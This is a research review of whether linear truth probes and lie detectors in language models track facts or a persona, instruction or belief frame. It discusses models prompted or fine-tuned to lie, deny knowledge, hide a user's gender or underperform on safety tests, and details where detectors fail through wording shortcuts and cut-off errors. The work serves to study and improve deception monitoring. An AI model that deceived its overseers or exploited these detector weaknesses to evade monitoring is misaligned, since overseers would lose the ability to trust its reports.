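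The truth direction seems to depend more on what the model is about to do at a token than on which token it is. In a control experiment, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* changed the last token of a prompt from a colon to a full stop, which hardly affected the direction. Removing the word "Answer" from the end of the prompt made the direction much more like the one for plain statements, even though the prompt still asked whether the statement was correct.

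The choice of layer may explain why two similar probes gave such different results on Llama. Both were trained on plain statements without chat formatting, but Von Klinski and colleagues used layer 18, while Sturgeon and colleagues chose layer 56 after finding that their probe worked on chat text only in deeper layers. The plain-facts probe scored only 0.766 even when both answers followed the ordinary assistant prompt, which means much of its weakness is unrelated to personas.

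### A small lift can still mean a failed ranking

The studies also ask different questions of the scores. The protection gap compares changes in two kinds of falsehood. An AUROC compares true answers with false ones while the model is in character. Suppose that the raw scores change as follows when the model becomes Darwin:

| | Before | As Darwin |
|---|---|---|
| The continents drift (true, Darwin would reject) | +1 | −1 |
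| The aether transmits light (false, Darwin would accept) | −1 | −2 |
| The Sun orbits the Earth (false, Darwin would reject) | −1 | −3 |

The protection gap is −1 − (−2) = 1. The true statement still has the highest score, so the AUROC is 1. But all three scores are now below 0, so a probe with a fixed cut-off at 0 would classify the true statement as false.

If the score for the aether had stayed at −1, Darwin's false belief would have gained nothing, but it would have tied with the true statement, and the probe could not have told them apart. In Sturgeon and colleagues' results at layer 30, the scores of true statements fell by more than those of the persona's false beliefs. The small lift they report is therefore good evidence that role-play doesn't make a persona's mistakes look like ordinary truths, but it doesn't guarantee that a probe can detect when a model in character is lying.

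## Lie detectors and the viewpoint they follow

Because a lie detector has to compare what a model says with what it holds true, it can go wrong on either side. Questions about a model's own knowledge show this most simply:

| | The model knows the answer | The model doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer" | Honest | Lie |
| "I don't know the answer" | Lie | Honest |

A detector might respond to the wording of a denial regardless of what the model knows, or its estimate of what the model knows might change with the character the model is playing. Here too, a linear probe can't simply add a signal for what the model knows to a signal for what it says, because knowing the answer makes one reply honest and the other a lie.

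### Labels that come from the instruction

The usual training recipe avoids this comparison. Researchers tell a model to be honest in half the examples and deceptive in the other half, then train a probe to tell the halves apart. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known version in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe it as follows:

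1. The system prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, or a deceptive one.
2. The researchers insert a statement as the model's reply, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". The same statement follows both prompts.
3. They discard the last five tokens, so the text breaks off before it has claimed anything.
4. Logistic regression learns to predict from the remaining activations which prompt the model received.

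The training data therefore contains no lies. Both classes contain the same unfinished sentences, labeled only by the instruction the model was given. Researchers hope the instruction creates an intention to deceive that also appears when a model deceives for its own reasons. According to Jayabahu, these probes did well in early tests, reaching AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on new kinds of strategic deception, including concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety tests.

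A detector also needs a cut-off score to flag lies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their detector caught 96% of the lies in a role-play test, using a cut-off meant to flag 1% of ordinary replies. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code, which set the cut-off from the scores of single tokens instead of whole replies. After they corrected it, the detector caught 73.2%. The correction doesn't change the AUROCs, because they don't depend on a cut-off.

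Jayabahu gives a formula for how often "the prompt said to deceive" agrees with "the model lied", assuming equal numbers of both prompts and questions on which the deceptive prompt calls for a lie:

agreement = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here each d is the share of replies that are lies under that prompt. If a model lies 2% of the time when told to be honest and 90% of the time when told to deceive, the label for lying matches the label for the instruction in ½(0.98 + 0.90) = 94% of cases. The more reliably a model follows the instruction, the harder it is to tell a probe that detects lying from one that detects the instruction. To separate them, Jayabahu looked only at replies given under the deceptive instruction in the ally-and-rival game, some of which were true anyway. Two tests had enough data, and the probes' AUROCs for telling lies from true replies were 0.607 and 0.080.

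A probe for the instruction, unlike one that follows the routed frame, would detect which character the prompt assigns but not whether a particular claim suits that character. It would score about 0.5 if a true and a false answer both followed the same persona prompt. In the shared-persona test of von Klinski and colleagues, the logistic-regression version of this probe scored fairly close to 0.5 on all three models.

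### How much the choice of prompt matters

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of prompts, the statements, the tokens and the layer. The prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the layer for 2.7% and the statements for 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts accounted for 71.0%. The researchers conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of the statements. The results support a weaker claim, that the prompts largely determine what a probe learns, which would also be true if the probe learned something about the prompts' wording.

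With the standard prompts, a probe averaged 0.689 across ten deception datasets. It scored only 0.374 on one set from the MASK benchmark, in which models are pressured to contradict facts they know. Picking the best of 16 more specific probes for each dataset, after seeing the results, raised the average to 0.797. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations did contain information that separated honest from deceptive replies.

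One of the standard probe's mistakes seems to come from following the viewpoint of the model's assigned role. The prompt makes the model a Boeing spokesperson and tells it to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The standard probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained with prompts about overt lies classified it correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role requires lying. But the truthful answer also violates the system prompt, so the probe may instead have been detecting disobedience.

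### Lies that nobody asked for

If these probes rely on the instruction, they should do worse without one. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested this on Llama-3.1-70B. Every prompt described a scenario and stated a relevant fact. Some prompts then told the model to be honest or to deceive, and that instruction determined whether the reply was labeled honest or deceptive. The others only gave the model an incentive to deceive, and GPT-4.1 Mini judged whether each reply was deceptive.

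| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed replies | Instructed replies | 1.000 |
| Uninstructed replies | Instructed replies | 0.999 |
| Uninstructed replies | Uninstructed replies | 0.981 |
| Instructed prompts, last token | Uninstructed replies | 0.918 |
| Uninstructed prompts, last token | Uninstructed prompts, last token | 0.604 |

Probes trained on uninstructed lies transferred almost perfectly to instructed ones, while those trained on instructed lies lost some accuracy on uninstructed ones. The gap was much larger when the probe also had to identify the type of deception. A probe trained on instructed replies recognised 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of omissions, although it classified 99.5% of the honest replies correctly.

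Luikham suggests that uninstructed deception may leave subtler traces, so a probe trained on it has to learn something more general. Another suggestion is that the judge's labels discourage the probe from relying on features of the setting. The second suggestion fits the view that an instruction offers an easy shortcut, but it can't be the full explanation, because the average difference between deceptive and honest replies pointed partly in the same direction in both settings. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with 0.01 expected by chance.

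The model's beliefs probably didn't change here, since the prompt states the fact. But a false reply in an uninstructed scenario also serves the role's interests, so a probe could learn to detect either that a reply is false or that it serves the role. Luikham's labels don't separate the two, and the study covers only one model.

### Truth in fiction and truth in the world

Other lie detectors start from truth instead of instructions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* trained probes on five kinds of statement:

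- Definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- Empirical, such as "Paris is the capital of France"
- Logical, such as "If a = b and b = c, then a equals c"
- Fictional, such as "Peter Pan can fly"
- Ethical, in which the reply judges whether a described action is wrong

In every set except the ethical one, the user asked for a fact and the researchers inserted a true or false statement as the reply. Probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well between all five sets, so a probe trained on facts about the world can also separate "Peter Pan can fly" from "Peter Pan cannot fly".

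Nobody called Peter Pan can fly in reality, so a probe that strictly followed reality shouldn't favour the claim that he can. A natural explanation is that the name leads the model to evaluate the statement within the story. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier had rejected "Harry Potter is real", but that sentence is explicitly about the real world, so the two results are compatible.

Familiarity could explain the transfer too. Text about Captain America often gives his real name as Steve Rogers and rarely as Tony Stark, so a probe could succeed by detecting familiar combinations of names. Marks and Tegmark ruled out a similar explanation for plain facts, but that doesn't rule it out for fiction. The study also doesn't test the same fictional statement from both viewpoints. A more direct test would be to take a claim that is true in a story but false in the world, ask about the story in one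 prompt and about reality in another, and see whether the probe's score changes.

The activations also contain signals specific to one kind of truth. After the researchers repeatedly removed directions that worked across several kinds, they could still find directions that separated true from false statements of one kind but performed close to chance on the rest. A probe trained only on fiction may therefore combine a general truth signal with one that applies mainly to stories.

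### When the prompt calls for falsehoods

Another dataset in the same study puts facts and expectations in conflict. The prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expects false statements. The researchers therefore labelled true statements as lies and false ones as honest. Most people would find these labels odd, and under Cooney and colleagues' definition, a statement the model believes can't be a lie.

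A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on other kinds of truth. If it had learned to detect whether a statement meets the user's expectations, it should have scored well, because people ordinarily expect true statements. It seems to have learned that true statements count as lies and applied that rule to the other kinds of truth. The low score is therefore evidence that this probe mostly tracked literal truth rather than the frame.

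Probes trained on the other kinds of truth did only slightly better than chance on this dataset. Under the two-part score, this may be because their weights on the expected value and the actual value roughly cancelled out.

The probe trained on all the datasets together also did well on this one. The researchers take this as evidence for a general truth direction, but if the probe uses only the two signals in the two-part score, the labels require it to give more weight to what the prompt calls for than to the facts. Let r now stand for whether a statement is what the prompt calls for. Ordinary statements then require α + β to be positive. The dishonest-person prompt requires α − β to be positive, because false statements count as honest there. Both conditions hold only if α is larger than the absolute value of β. Jayabahu's mixed-fitted probes learned to give more weight to the facts, because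 their labels followed the facts in both contexts.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also cites *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that probes track the answer a model is told to give rather than the truth. Long and colleagues told models to judge statements either correctly or incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on simple statements fell from 97% to 10% under the instruction to answer incorrectly. Under either instruction, linear probes applied just before the answer could predict whether the model was supposed to say "True" or "False".

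However, Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each instruction. When the instruction is always to give the wrong answer, the instructed answer is the opposite of the truth. A linear probe that reads the truth can then predict the instructed answer by reversing its sign, so the result fits either interpretation. Applying the probe from the truthful condition unchanged to the deceptive one would have shown whether it followed the truth or the instructed answer.

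### Agreeing with an expert

The sycophancy dataset in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* starts with science and mathematics questions that Llama has already answered. The researchers ask each question again as a user with impressive credentials who prefers a particular answer. If Llama first answered A but switches to D when the user prefers D, they count D as a lie. In the comparison cases, the user prefers A and Llama keeps A. Llama agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement.

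Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements scored 0.62 on this dataset. They scored 0.74 on the base version of the same model, before the post-training that turned it into a chat assistant. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the scores were 0.59 on the chat model and 0.74 on the base model. The researchers propose that post-training moves the representation of sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood, and that this may help explain why chat models flatter users more. On the Qwen models they tested, the difference appeared only when they trained the probes with a stronger penalty on large weights.

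If a probe followed the user's viewpoint, it would score both D and A as true and end up near 0.5. The same would happen if the professor had persuaded the model. Llama switched its answer on only 8.5% of questions, and did so less often when it had been confident or when its first answer was right. A model sincerely open to correction would behave much like this. The researchers recorded the model's view before the user gave an opinion but not afterwards, so some of the supposed lies may be changes of mind. Asking the model whether its new answer is true, as *Not One Belief* does, would help identify these cases.

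### Test models whose beliefs have been checked

Cooney and colleagues address this problem more directly. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they denied. They then trained 13 models of their own, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Some of these believe that the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. When the user asks for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", these models use the feminine form. When the user asks them directly what gender the user is, they reason in their private notes that the user is female and that they should deny knowing this, and then they deny it.

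The researchers kept only replies in which these notes, known as the chain of thought, clearly showed the belief. The notes were part of the training data, so they might not reflect what drives the answer. As a further check, the researchers used new tasks in which gender mattered only indirectly. With the two base models, the intended assumption appeared in 60% and 78% of cases. Models trained to underperform in mathematics mentioned doing so on 94% of new questions.

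The training examples for their follow-up probe, which reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?", come from three kinds of instruction:

| Instruction | Reply to a question about a city | "Did you lie?" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be honest | True | No | Honest |
| Lie, then confess | False | Yes | Lie |
| Lie, then deny it | False | No | Lie |

Because "No" occurs in both classes, the probe can't rely on that word alone. It could still rely on the instruction.

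For comparison, the researchers tested an instruction-trained probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type and a classifier that uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. The figures are medians across models:

| | Prompted lies: balanced accuracy | Prompted lies: AUROC | Trained lies: balanced accuracy | Trained lies: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-trained probe | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
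| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The instruction-trained probe lost nearly all its balanced accuracy on trained lies but kept a fair part of its ranking ability, so much of the problem was the cut-off. Another language model that read the private notes reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favors that model because the researchers had selected replies whose notes revealed the belief.

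In a control that helps explain the failures, the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret as an instruction, without fine-tuning it. The instruction-trained probe still did no better than chance at its cut-off, so this type of lie was difficult for it even when the model was instructed to lie. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its later drop.

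The belief checks make it less likely that the trained models had stopped believing what they denied. They don't show whether a model denies its knowledge as itself or as a character who keeps secrets. Cooney and colleagues leave the effect of personas to later work. The result is consistent with the detectors relying on some shortcut that fine-tuning disrupts, and it isn't evidence for or against frame-tracking.

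All the detectors were better at catching prompted lies in models with greater general ability. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the rank correlation between general ability and detection performance ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. But in this test, honest and false answers followed different prompts, so larger models might just have a clearer representation of the instruction to lie. Cooney and colleagues did not measure how detection of trained lies changes with scale.

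### Denials in Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four models. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, give its published results for an instruction-trained probe on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Dataset | AUROC |
|---|---|
| A game that involves convincing others | 1.00 |
| Instructed deception | 0.95 |
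| Insider trading | 0.93 |
| A model trained to hide the user's gender | 0.45 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.41 |
| Denying knowledge of hazardous answers | 0.12 |

The probe did well where the prompt encouraged lying and badly where the lie came from the model's own training. This again suggests that the probe relies on features of the prompt, but some of the labels are questionable. When Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the hazardous questions, it disagreed with the answer marked as correct for 34% of the supposed lies. It is also doubtful whether the model that hides the user's gender was lying, since in one version it assumed the intended gender in only 49% of indirect tests.

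The probe's score of 0.12 may reflect only the wording of the replies. Of the 139 lies in this dataset, 125 deny knowing the answer, while only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies do. A detector using only the text would score 0.916 if it flagged every denial as a lie, and 0.084 if it treated every denial as honest. The apparent reversal could also mean that the probe follows the viewpoint of a cautious assistant who isn't supposed to know dangerous things, but wording is the simpler explanation.

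The probe's behaviour also depends heavily on the layer. Liars' Bench used layer 20. When Al Zami and colleagues followed the same recipe at layer 40, the AUROC rose to 0.936, but the probe still caught no lies at the benchmark's cut-off.

### Separating what a model knows from how it speaks

Al Zami and colleagues tried to measure knowledge and persona separately. For the persona direction, they had a model play deceptive and honest characters, averaged the activations for each character, and subtracted the honest average from the deceptive one. For the knowledge direction, they used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They inserted the same denials after every question and computed

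k = average activation when the model knows − average activation when nobody could know

The wording of the reply cancels out because it is the same on both sides.

They then compared lies and honest denials with the same wording. On Llama, for example, 78 lies and 112 honest replies all read "I do not know the answer." As a further control, they scored 1,000 random directions on the same replies:

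| AUROC | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral Small 24B | Qwen2.5-72B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge direction | 0.793 | 0.840 | 0.602 | 0.585 |
| Best persona direction | 0.721 | 0.784 | 0.550 | 0.624 |
| Exceeded by 2.5% of random directions | 0.733 | 0.755 | 0.584 | 0.622 |

An AUROC of 0.72 would normally suggest a modest but real signal, but here a randomly chosen direction can reach it. The persona directions clearly beat that score only on Mistral. On Llama, the persona direction built from characters who deny or admit what they know flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, but none of the honest replies that claimed knowledge. It evidently detected the wording of a denial. This is the best-supported case of a shortcut among these studies.

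The knowledge direction did better on Llama and Mistral, and slightly better on Qwen. The Gemma result rests on only 34 lies. Even where the direction worked, the lies and honest denials answered different questions, so it may partly detect the type of question. A simple text classifier could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones 95% of the time.

Knowledge alone also can't identify a lie, since a model that truthfully claims to know an answer knows it too. Across all replies in the Llama dataset, the knowledge direction scored 0.865, but its score fell to 0.349 when the researchers removed its overlap with a direction for the wording of a denial. We would expect a low score if the remaining signal reflects knowledge, because most of the honest replies claim to know the answer.

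This approach could help with a model that deceives by playing someone who sincerely doesn't know. The model's denial would be honest from the character's viewpoint, but the model would still have the knowledge. But the evidence from models with hidden knowledge is mixed. On the models trained to hide the user's gender, the knowledge direction scored 0.861 for Llama, slightly above the random limit of 0.824, and 0.440 for Mistral.

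The sum of the two directions averaged an AUROC of 0.906 on five Liars' Bench datasets for Llama, about the same as a persona direction alone (0.899). A supervised instruction-trained probe at the same layer averaged 0.778. But when Al Zami and colleagues set cut-offs that flagged only 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors they compared caught even half the lies on any of the four models.

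## How to train and test a probe so that frame and truth come apart

The facts and the routed frame must conflict in some training examples for a probe to learn to track the facts rather than the frame. They must also conflict in some test examples for the test to show which one the probe tracks. Jayabahu's mixed-fitted probes, the opposite-day retraining and the training questions that require a wrong answer all rely on this principle.

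A few conflicting examples may not be enough. Take the mass-mean probe from the earlier calculation, where the routed value shifts activations by ±p and the actual value by ±q along a perpendicular line. If the two values disagree in a share d of the training examples, the score becomes

score = 2p²(1 − 2d)·r + 2q²·a

If p² is three times q², the probe ranks conflicting statements backwards until a third of its training examples contain a conflict, and it ignores the routed value only when half of them do. Logistic regression should need fewer conflicts, because its loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes on those examples.

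### Models that answer for Alice or for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built such conflicts into the models themselves. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on 12 sets of two-choice questions. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake if it contained Bob. For example, when asked whether Bob thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere, they learned to say yes if the city lies east of Greenwich, which puts Sydney in the north and New York in the south.

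A probe trained only on Alice's prompts has the same problem as one trained on ally trials, since the right answer is always the one the model is about to give. Mallen and colleagues pointed out this ambiguity and tested how the probes resolved it. They applied them unchanged to Bob's prompts and calculated

share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the right answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in his own prompts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between them. It recovered 75% when the researchers trained it on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so recovering 75% of the gap corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79.

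These probes therefore mostly tracked the facts, although their training data didn't require it. The hemisphere questions are especially relevant because they explicitly ask what Bob thinks. Logistic regression still recovered 90% of the gap on the hard ones, which is good evidence that a probe can track the facts while the model answers from someone else's viewpoint.

Probes in the middle layers usually followed the facts, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output, much as in the ally-and-rival game. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest layer where a probe achieves at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over guessing. If the best AUROC is 0.90, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.88. They calculate this threshold from the kind of data used for training, so choosing a layer doesn't require any of Bob's prompts.

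Probes trained without labels did worse when Bob's prompts were added. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions from both characters. For principal component analysis, the share fell from 54% to 36%. Conflicting examples seem to help only when labels show which side is true.

Researchers still use quirky models as a benchmark, for example in *MechELK* (2026). But these models learned Bob's mistakes through fine-tuning on one narrow task at a time, and a single name triggers them. A model that processes text about a stranger's mistaken belief has not been fine-tuned this way, so its activations may behave differently.

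### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann found that classifiers trained on positive sentences often judge negated ones as if the "not" weren't there. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explains this with two directions in the activations. One separates true from false statements in general, and the other reverses when a statement contains a negation.

Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let n be +1 for a positive statement and −1 for a negated one. A probe that picks up both directions gives

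score = g·t + s·(t × n)

The same two-part score applies here, with negation in place of Anna's viewpoint. If s is larger than g, a probe trained only on positive statements ranks false negated statements above true ones. Adding labelled negations to the training data provides the missing equation.

The method in *Truth is Universal* uses both affirmative and negated statements. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* describes it as finding a truth direction by least squares and a negation direction by logistic regression, then combining an activation's positions along the two into a probability. *Truth is Universal* reports 95% accuracy on realistic scenarios in which LLaMA3-8B-Instruct produced the lies, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS.

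Adding negated statements to the training data corrects for negation, but it doesn't train the probe to ignore Anna. In a discussion of the paper, an author acknowledged that the general direction could combine other features, since nobody can test every change in the data. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* has since found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks, so the best layer for a "general" probe depends on the task.

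Variety in the training data seems to matter more than quantity. Liu and colleagues trained a probe on more than 40 datasets, and it performed well with an average of only ten examples from each. This suggests adding many kinds of frame that conflict with the truth, such as beliefs, paintings and personas, before adding more examples of any one kind.

### Reading who has which property

Another approach is to avoid the true-or-false verdict and read out what the text says about each person. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, did this with a 13-billion-parameter model. For a text such as "Greg lives in Peru. Laura lives in Italy", their method works as follows:

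1. Separate linear probes look for names, countries, foods and occupations at each token. Each outputs a value, such as "Peru", or nothing.
2. A similarity score measures how strongly the model associates two tokens, using about 50 directions that carry information about which name belongs with which property.
3. Each property goes to the name with the highest similarity.
4. The output is a list of propositions, such as LivesIn(Greg, Peru).

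One experiment compared prompts with and without the opening instruction "Always answer the opposite." Without it, asking the model directly recovered the full set of propositions for every text, and the probes recovered it for 97% of texts. With it, direct questions recovered the full set for 7% of texts and the probes for 98%. The probes read the activations where the text mentions each name and property, so the model's eventual answer had little effect on their results.

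This is encouraging for monitoring, but Feng and colleagues count a probe as faithful if it matches the input text, and their texts contain only plain assertions about two people. Suppose a text instead reads "Anna believes Greg lives in Italy. In reality Greg lives in Peru." The method's propositions have a place for a name and a value but none for a frame, so it has to assign Italy to one of the two names. It would output either LivesIn(Greg, Italy) or LivesIn(Anna, Italy), and both are wrong.

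If the model stores believed and actual values in a shared format, as Steele and colleagues found for colours, the country probe would detect Italy equally well whether it was the believed or the actual country. Adding a probe for the frame might fix this, since the frame was readable at the colour word in their experiments. The output could then be "Anna believes: LivesIn(Greg, Italy)". A separate frame label would also get around a limit of linear truth probes, which can't multiply a value signal by a frame signal. Nobody seems to have tried combining the two probes. Texts with several believers could be difficult, because the similarity score already had trouble distinguishing the second and third people in texts about three people.

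### What the wording gives away

Even a well-chosen conflict can mislead if the wording of the statements reveals the label. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how well wording alone predicts the labels of the statements that Marks and Tegmark used, by training ordinary text classifiers on short runs of letters and words, without a language model. A probe has to be more accurate than these classifiers to show that a model's activations add anything to what the wording reveals.

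| Training statements | Test statements | Wording alone | Published probes, 13B and 70B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" comparisons | Same kind | 99% | – |
| City locations | Same kind | 46% | – |
| Both kinds of number comparison | Spanish translations | 49% | 97% and 97% |
| City locations | The same, negated | 35% | 75% and 37% |
| "Larger than" comparisons | "Smaller than" comparisons | 0% | 7% and 55% |

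The 99% in the first row makes sense because a statement that begins "Ninety-five is larger than" is nearly always true. A high score on number comparisons alone is therefore weak evidence about a model. The transfer to Spanish translations is much stronger evidence. If we take 100% as the ceiling, the probes recovered (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 94%, of the accuracy that the wording couldn't provide.

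The last row matters most for frames. A text classifier with no information about truth got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because statements with a large first number tend to be true in one dataset and false in the other. So a reversed ranking doesn't by itself show that a probe follows another viewpoint. The 70-billion-parameter model's result on negated cities is also close to the floor. The text classifier memorised pairs of cities and countries whose labels flip when "not" appears, and the probe may have done something similar.

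The probe that identified the frame perfectly at the colour word needs a baseline too, because a classifier given the words "Anna believes" could presumably do the same. The probe's success doesn't show that the model has computed anything beyond the nearby wording.

### Controls with random labels

A powerful probe can also memorise. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control task that gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears. If the real task is to identify parts of speech, the control might label every "cat" a verb and every "run" a preposition. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control.

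In tests on ELMo, an earlier language model, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Although the two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, the network could have learned much of it by memorising words. Shrinking the network's hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and hardly changed its accuracy.

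*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that random labels don't isolate the probe's contribution, because activations encode which word is present and a probe can use that to look up the label. Selectivity is therefore useful as a warning sign but doesn't measure how much the model knows.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which studies steps in a chain of reasoning, uses two controls that may be the most useful ones for frames. The first gives every activation at the same position in the chain the same random label. The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. We could adapt both by grouping activations by frame instead of position. In the first control, every statement about Anna's view would then get one random label and every statement about Ben's view another, so a probe could succeed only by detecting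 whose view is at issue. The second would keep the proportion of true labels in each frame but break the link between labels and particular statements. If a probe trained on the real labels does no better than one trained on the shuffled labels, it isn't separating true from false within a frame.

### A crossed test of frame and truth

Each part of the test proposed below uses a published method, but nobody appears to have combined them. The test varies a statement's frame and truth independently, then intervenes on the slot and the router while the probe stays fixed.

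1. **Write two sets of texts.** In one, the prompt states both values, as with Anna's blue cup that is really red. In the other, it states only Anna's mistake about a fact that the model learned in training, such as "Anna believes the capital of France is Lyon." Keep only facts that the model answers correctly and consistently as its ordinary self.
2. **Include cases where the frames agree.** Anna should sometimes be right, and some statements should name a third value that is wrong in both frames. A statement can then match both values, either one or neither, even when the prompt always asks for Anna's view.
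3. **Select the frame before the statement.** An instruction such as "Answer as Anna would" or "Answer according to the facts" comes first, followed by the same words each time, "The cup is blue."
4. **Freeze the probe.** Train it on plain statements and don't refit it for any condition. A second probe, trained on texts that contain conflicts, can go through the same test.
5. **Check the model's answer.** Stop at "The cup is" and record which colour the model would give. This establishes the routed frame without relying on the probe.
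6. **Swap the router.** At the same point, copy in the router directions from a text with the other frame. Then complete the statement and score it.
7. **Swap the slot.** In separate runs, replace the colour in Anna's clause and the colour in the reality clause, leaving the router alone.

The third step avoids the easy mistake of using "Anna thinks the cup is blue" as the test statement. That statement is true in reality because she does think so. A probe that follows the facts and one that follows Anna should both accept it, so the test would not distinguish them.

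We have to make the swaps earlier in the model than the activation the probe reads. If we change that activation directly, the probe's raw score moves by w·RRᵀ(h_donor − h), which measures only how much the probe's direction overlaps with the swapped directions. That overlap is worth calculating, but it doesn't show that the router affects the probe through the model's own processing.

OLMo-2-7B would be a sensible first model, because deleting its router nearly eliminated correct answers about both belief and reality. Qwen2.5-7B would be riskier, because the routing result passed a stricter check in only three of five repetitions. Steele and colleagues have released suitable texts that could supply much of the first half. However, they obtained their directions by fitting, and Feng and colleagues found that similarly fitted directions could swap two people's properties but failed with a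 third person. The test should therefore use different names, objects and verbs from those used to find the slot and router.

### What each kind of probe should do

The table gives illustrative scores for a text in which Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red. A score of +1 means "true". The first three kinds of probe each follow one thing, and the last is the mixture from the earlier example, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.3.

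| Frame and statement | Routed frame | Actual value | Likelihood | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality, "The cup is red" | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1.2 |
| Reality, "The cup is blue" | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.2 |
| Anna, "The cup is blue" | +1 | −1 | +1 | +0.6 |
| Anna, "The cup is red" | −1 | +1 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Anna, "Blue is what the cup is" | +1 | −1 | −1 | +0.6 |
| Anna, "The cup is blue", router swapped to reality | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.2 |
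| Anna, "The cup is blue", her colour swapped to green | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.2 |
| Anna, "The cup is blue", real colour swapped to blue | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1.2 |

The first four rows are enough to estimate α and β. The reality frame gives α + β = 1.2 and Anna's frame gives α − β = 0.6, so α is 0.9 and β is 0.3. The swaps then test whether the router causes the change in score. An instruction to answer as Anna changes many things besides the router, including the wording of the prompt. If swapping only the router lowers the mixture's score by 1.8, which is twice α, the routing account has direct support. If the instruction changes the score but the router swap doesn't, the probe is probably responding to something else in the prompt.

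Likelihood needs its own row because the model normally gives the routed value a high probability. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their truth probe may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief. The unusual wording in the fifth row keeps the meaning of "The cup is blue" but makes the words less likely. The test would need several such wordings, because a probe might also respond to odd grammar.

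Varying the slot and the router separately could reveal a pattern that the table leaves out. A probe's score might follow Anna's opinion whenever the text states one, whichever frame the question selects. Changing the colour in her opinion would then change the score, but swapping the router would not. This could explain a reversal like those on Nora's arithmetic, where the prompt described a belief but didn't include an instruction to express it.

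A router swap that has no effect would be harder to interpret. The model may select the frame again from the instruction as it processes later tokens, which would undo the swap. Repeating the swap at each of those tokens, in a layer before the one the probe reads, would help rule this out. The experiment also needs two comparison swaps, one with random directions and one from a text with the same frame. The same-frame swap should change nothing, but a swap of this kind disrupted Qwen models' answers.

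The set of learned facts allows fewer swaps, because no clause in the prompt says that the capital is Paris. It also tests whether the model handles recalled facts with the same mechanism it uses for the coloured cups. If a router fitted on the cups can switch the answer between Lyon and Paris, the model probably does. If the router can't, the researchers would have to look for a separate one before drawing any conclusion about the probe.

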